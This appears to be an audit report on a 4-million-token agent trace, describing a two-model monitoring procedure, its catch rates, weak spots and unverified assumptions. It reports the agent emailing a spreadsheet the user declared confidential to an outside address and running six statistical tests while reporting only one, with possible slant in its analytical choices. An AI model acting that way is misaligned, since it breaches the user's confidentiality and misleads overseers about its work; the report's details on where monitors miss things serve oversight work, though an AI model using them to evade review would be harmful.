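> The audit covers one trace of 4 million tokens, which the developer supplied with the command log. Model A read the whole trace twice, in 160 pieces of 25,000 tokens. Model B reread the pieces that Model A flagged, and a statistician read the passages around 40 analytical choices. The user declared a spreadsheet confidential in piece 12, and the agent emailed it to an outside address in piece 140. A person has read both passages. According to the log, the agent also ran six statistical tests but reported only one. The log contains 412 paid requests, which matches the provider's invoice and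 is within the limit of 500. The models found no forbidden command. In a test on traces of this length, the same procedure caught 90 of 100 planted commands and flagged 20 of 1,000 clean traces. It did worst in the middle of a piece, where it caught 26 of 33. The test used the current versions of both models and of the agent. The audit does not settle whether the agent slanted its research. Of its 40 analytical choices, 32 favoured its conclusion, but an honest analysis could produce the same pattern, and no test has measured how well this procedure detects slant. The audit relies on the developer's word that the log is complete and that each command ran as logged. It also assumes that neither model concealed anything it found. The developer's staff invented the planted faults, so the catch rate may be lower for faults they did not think of.
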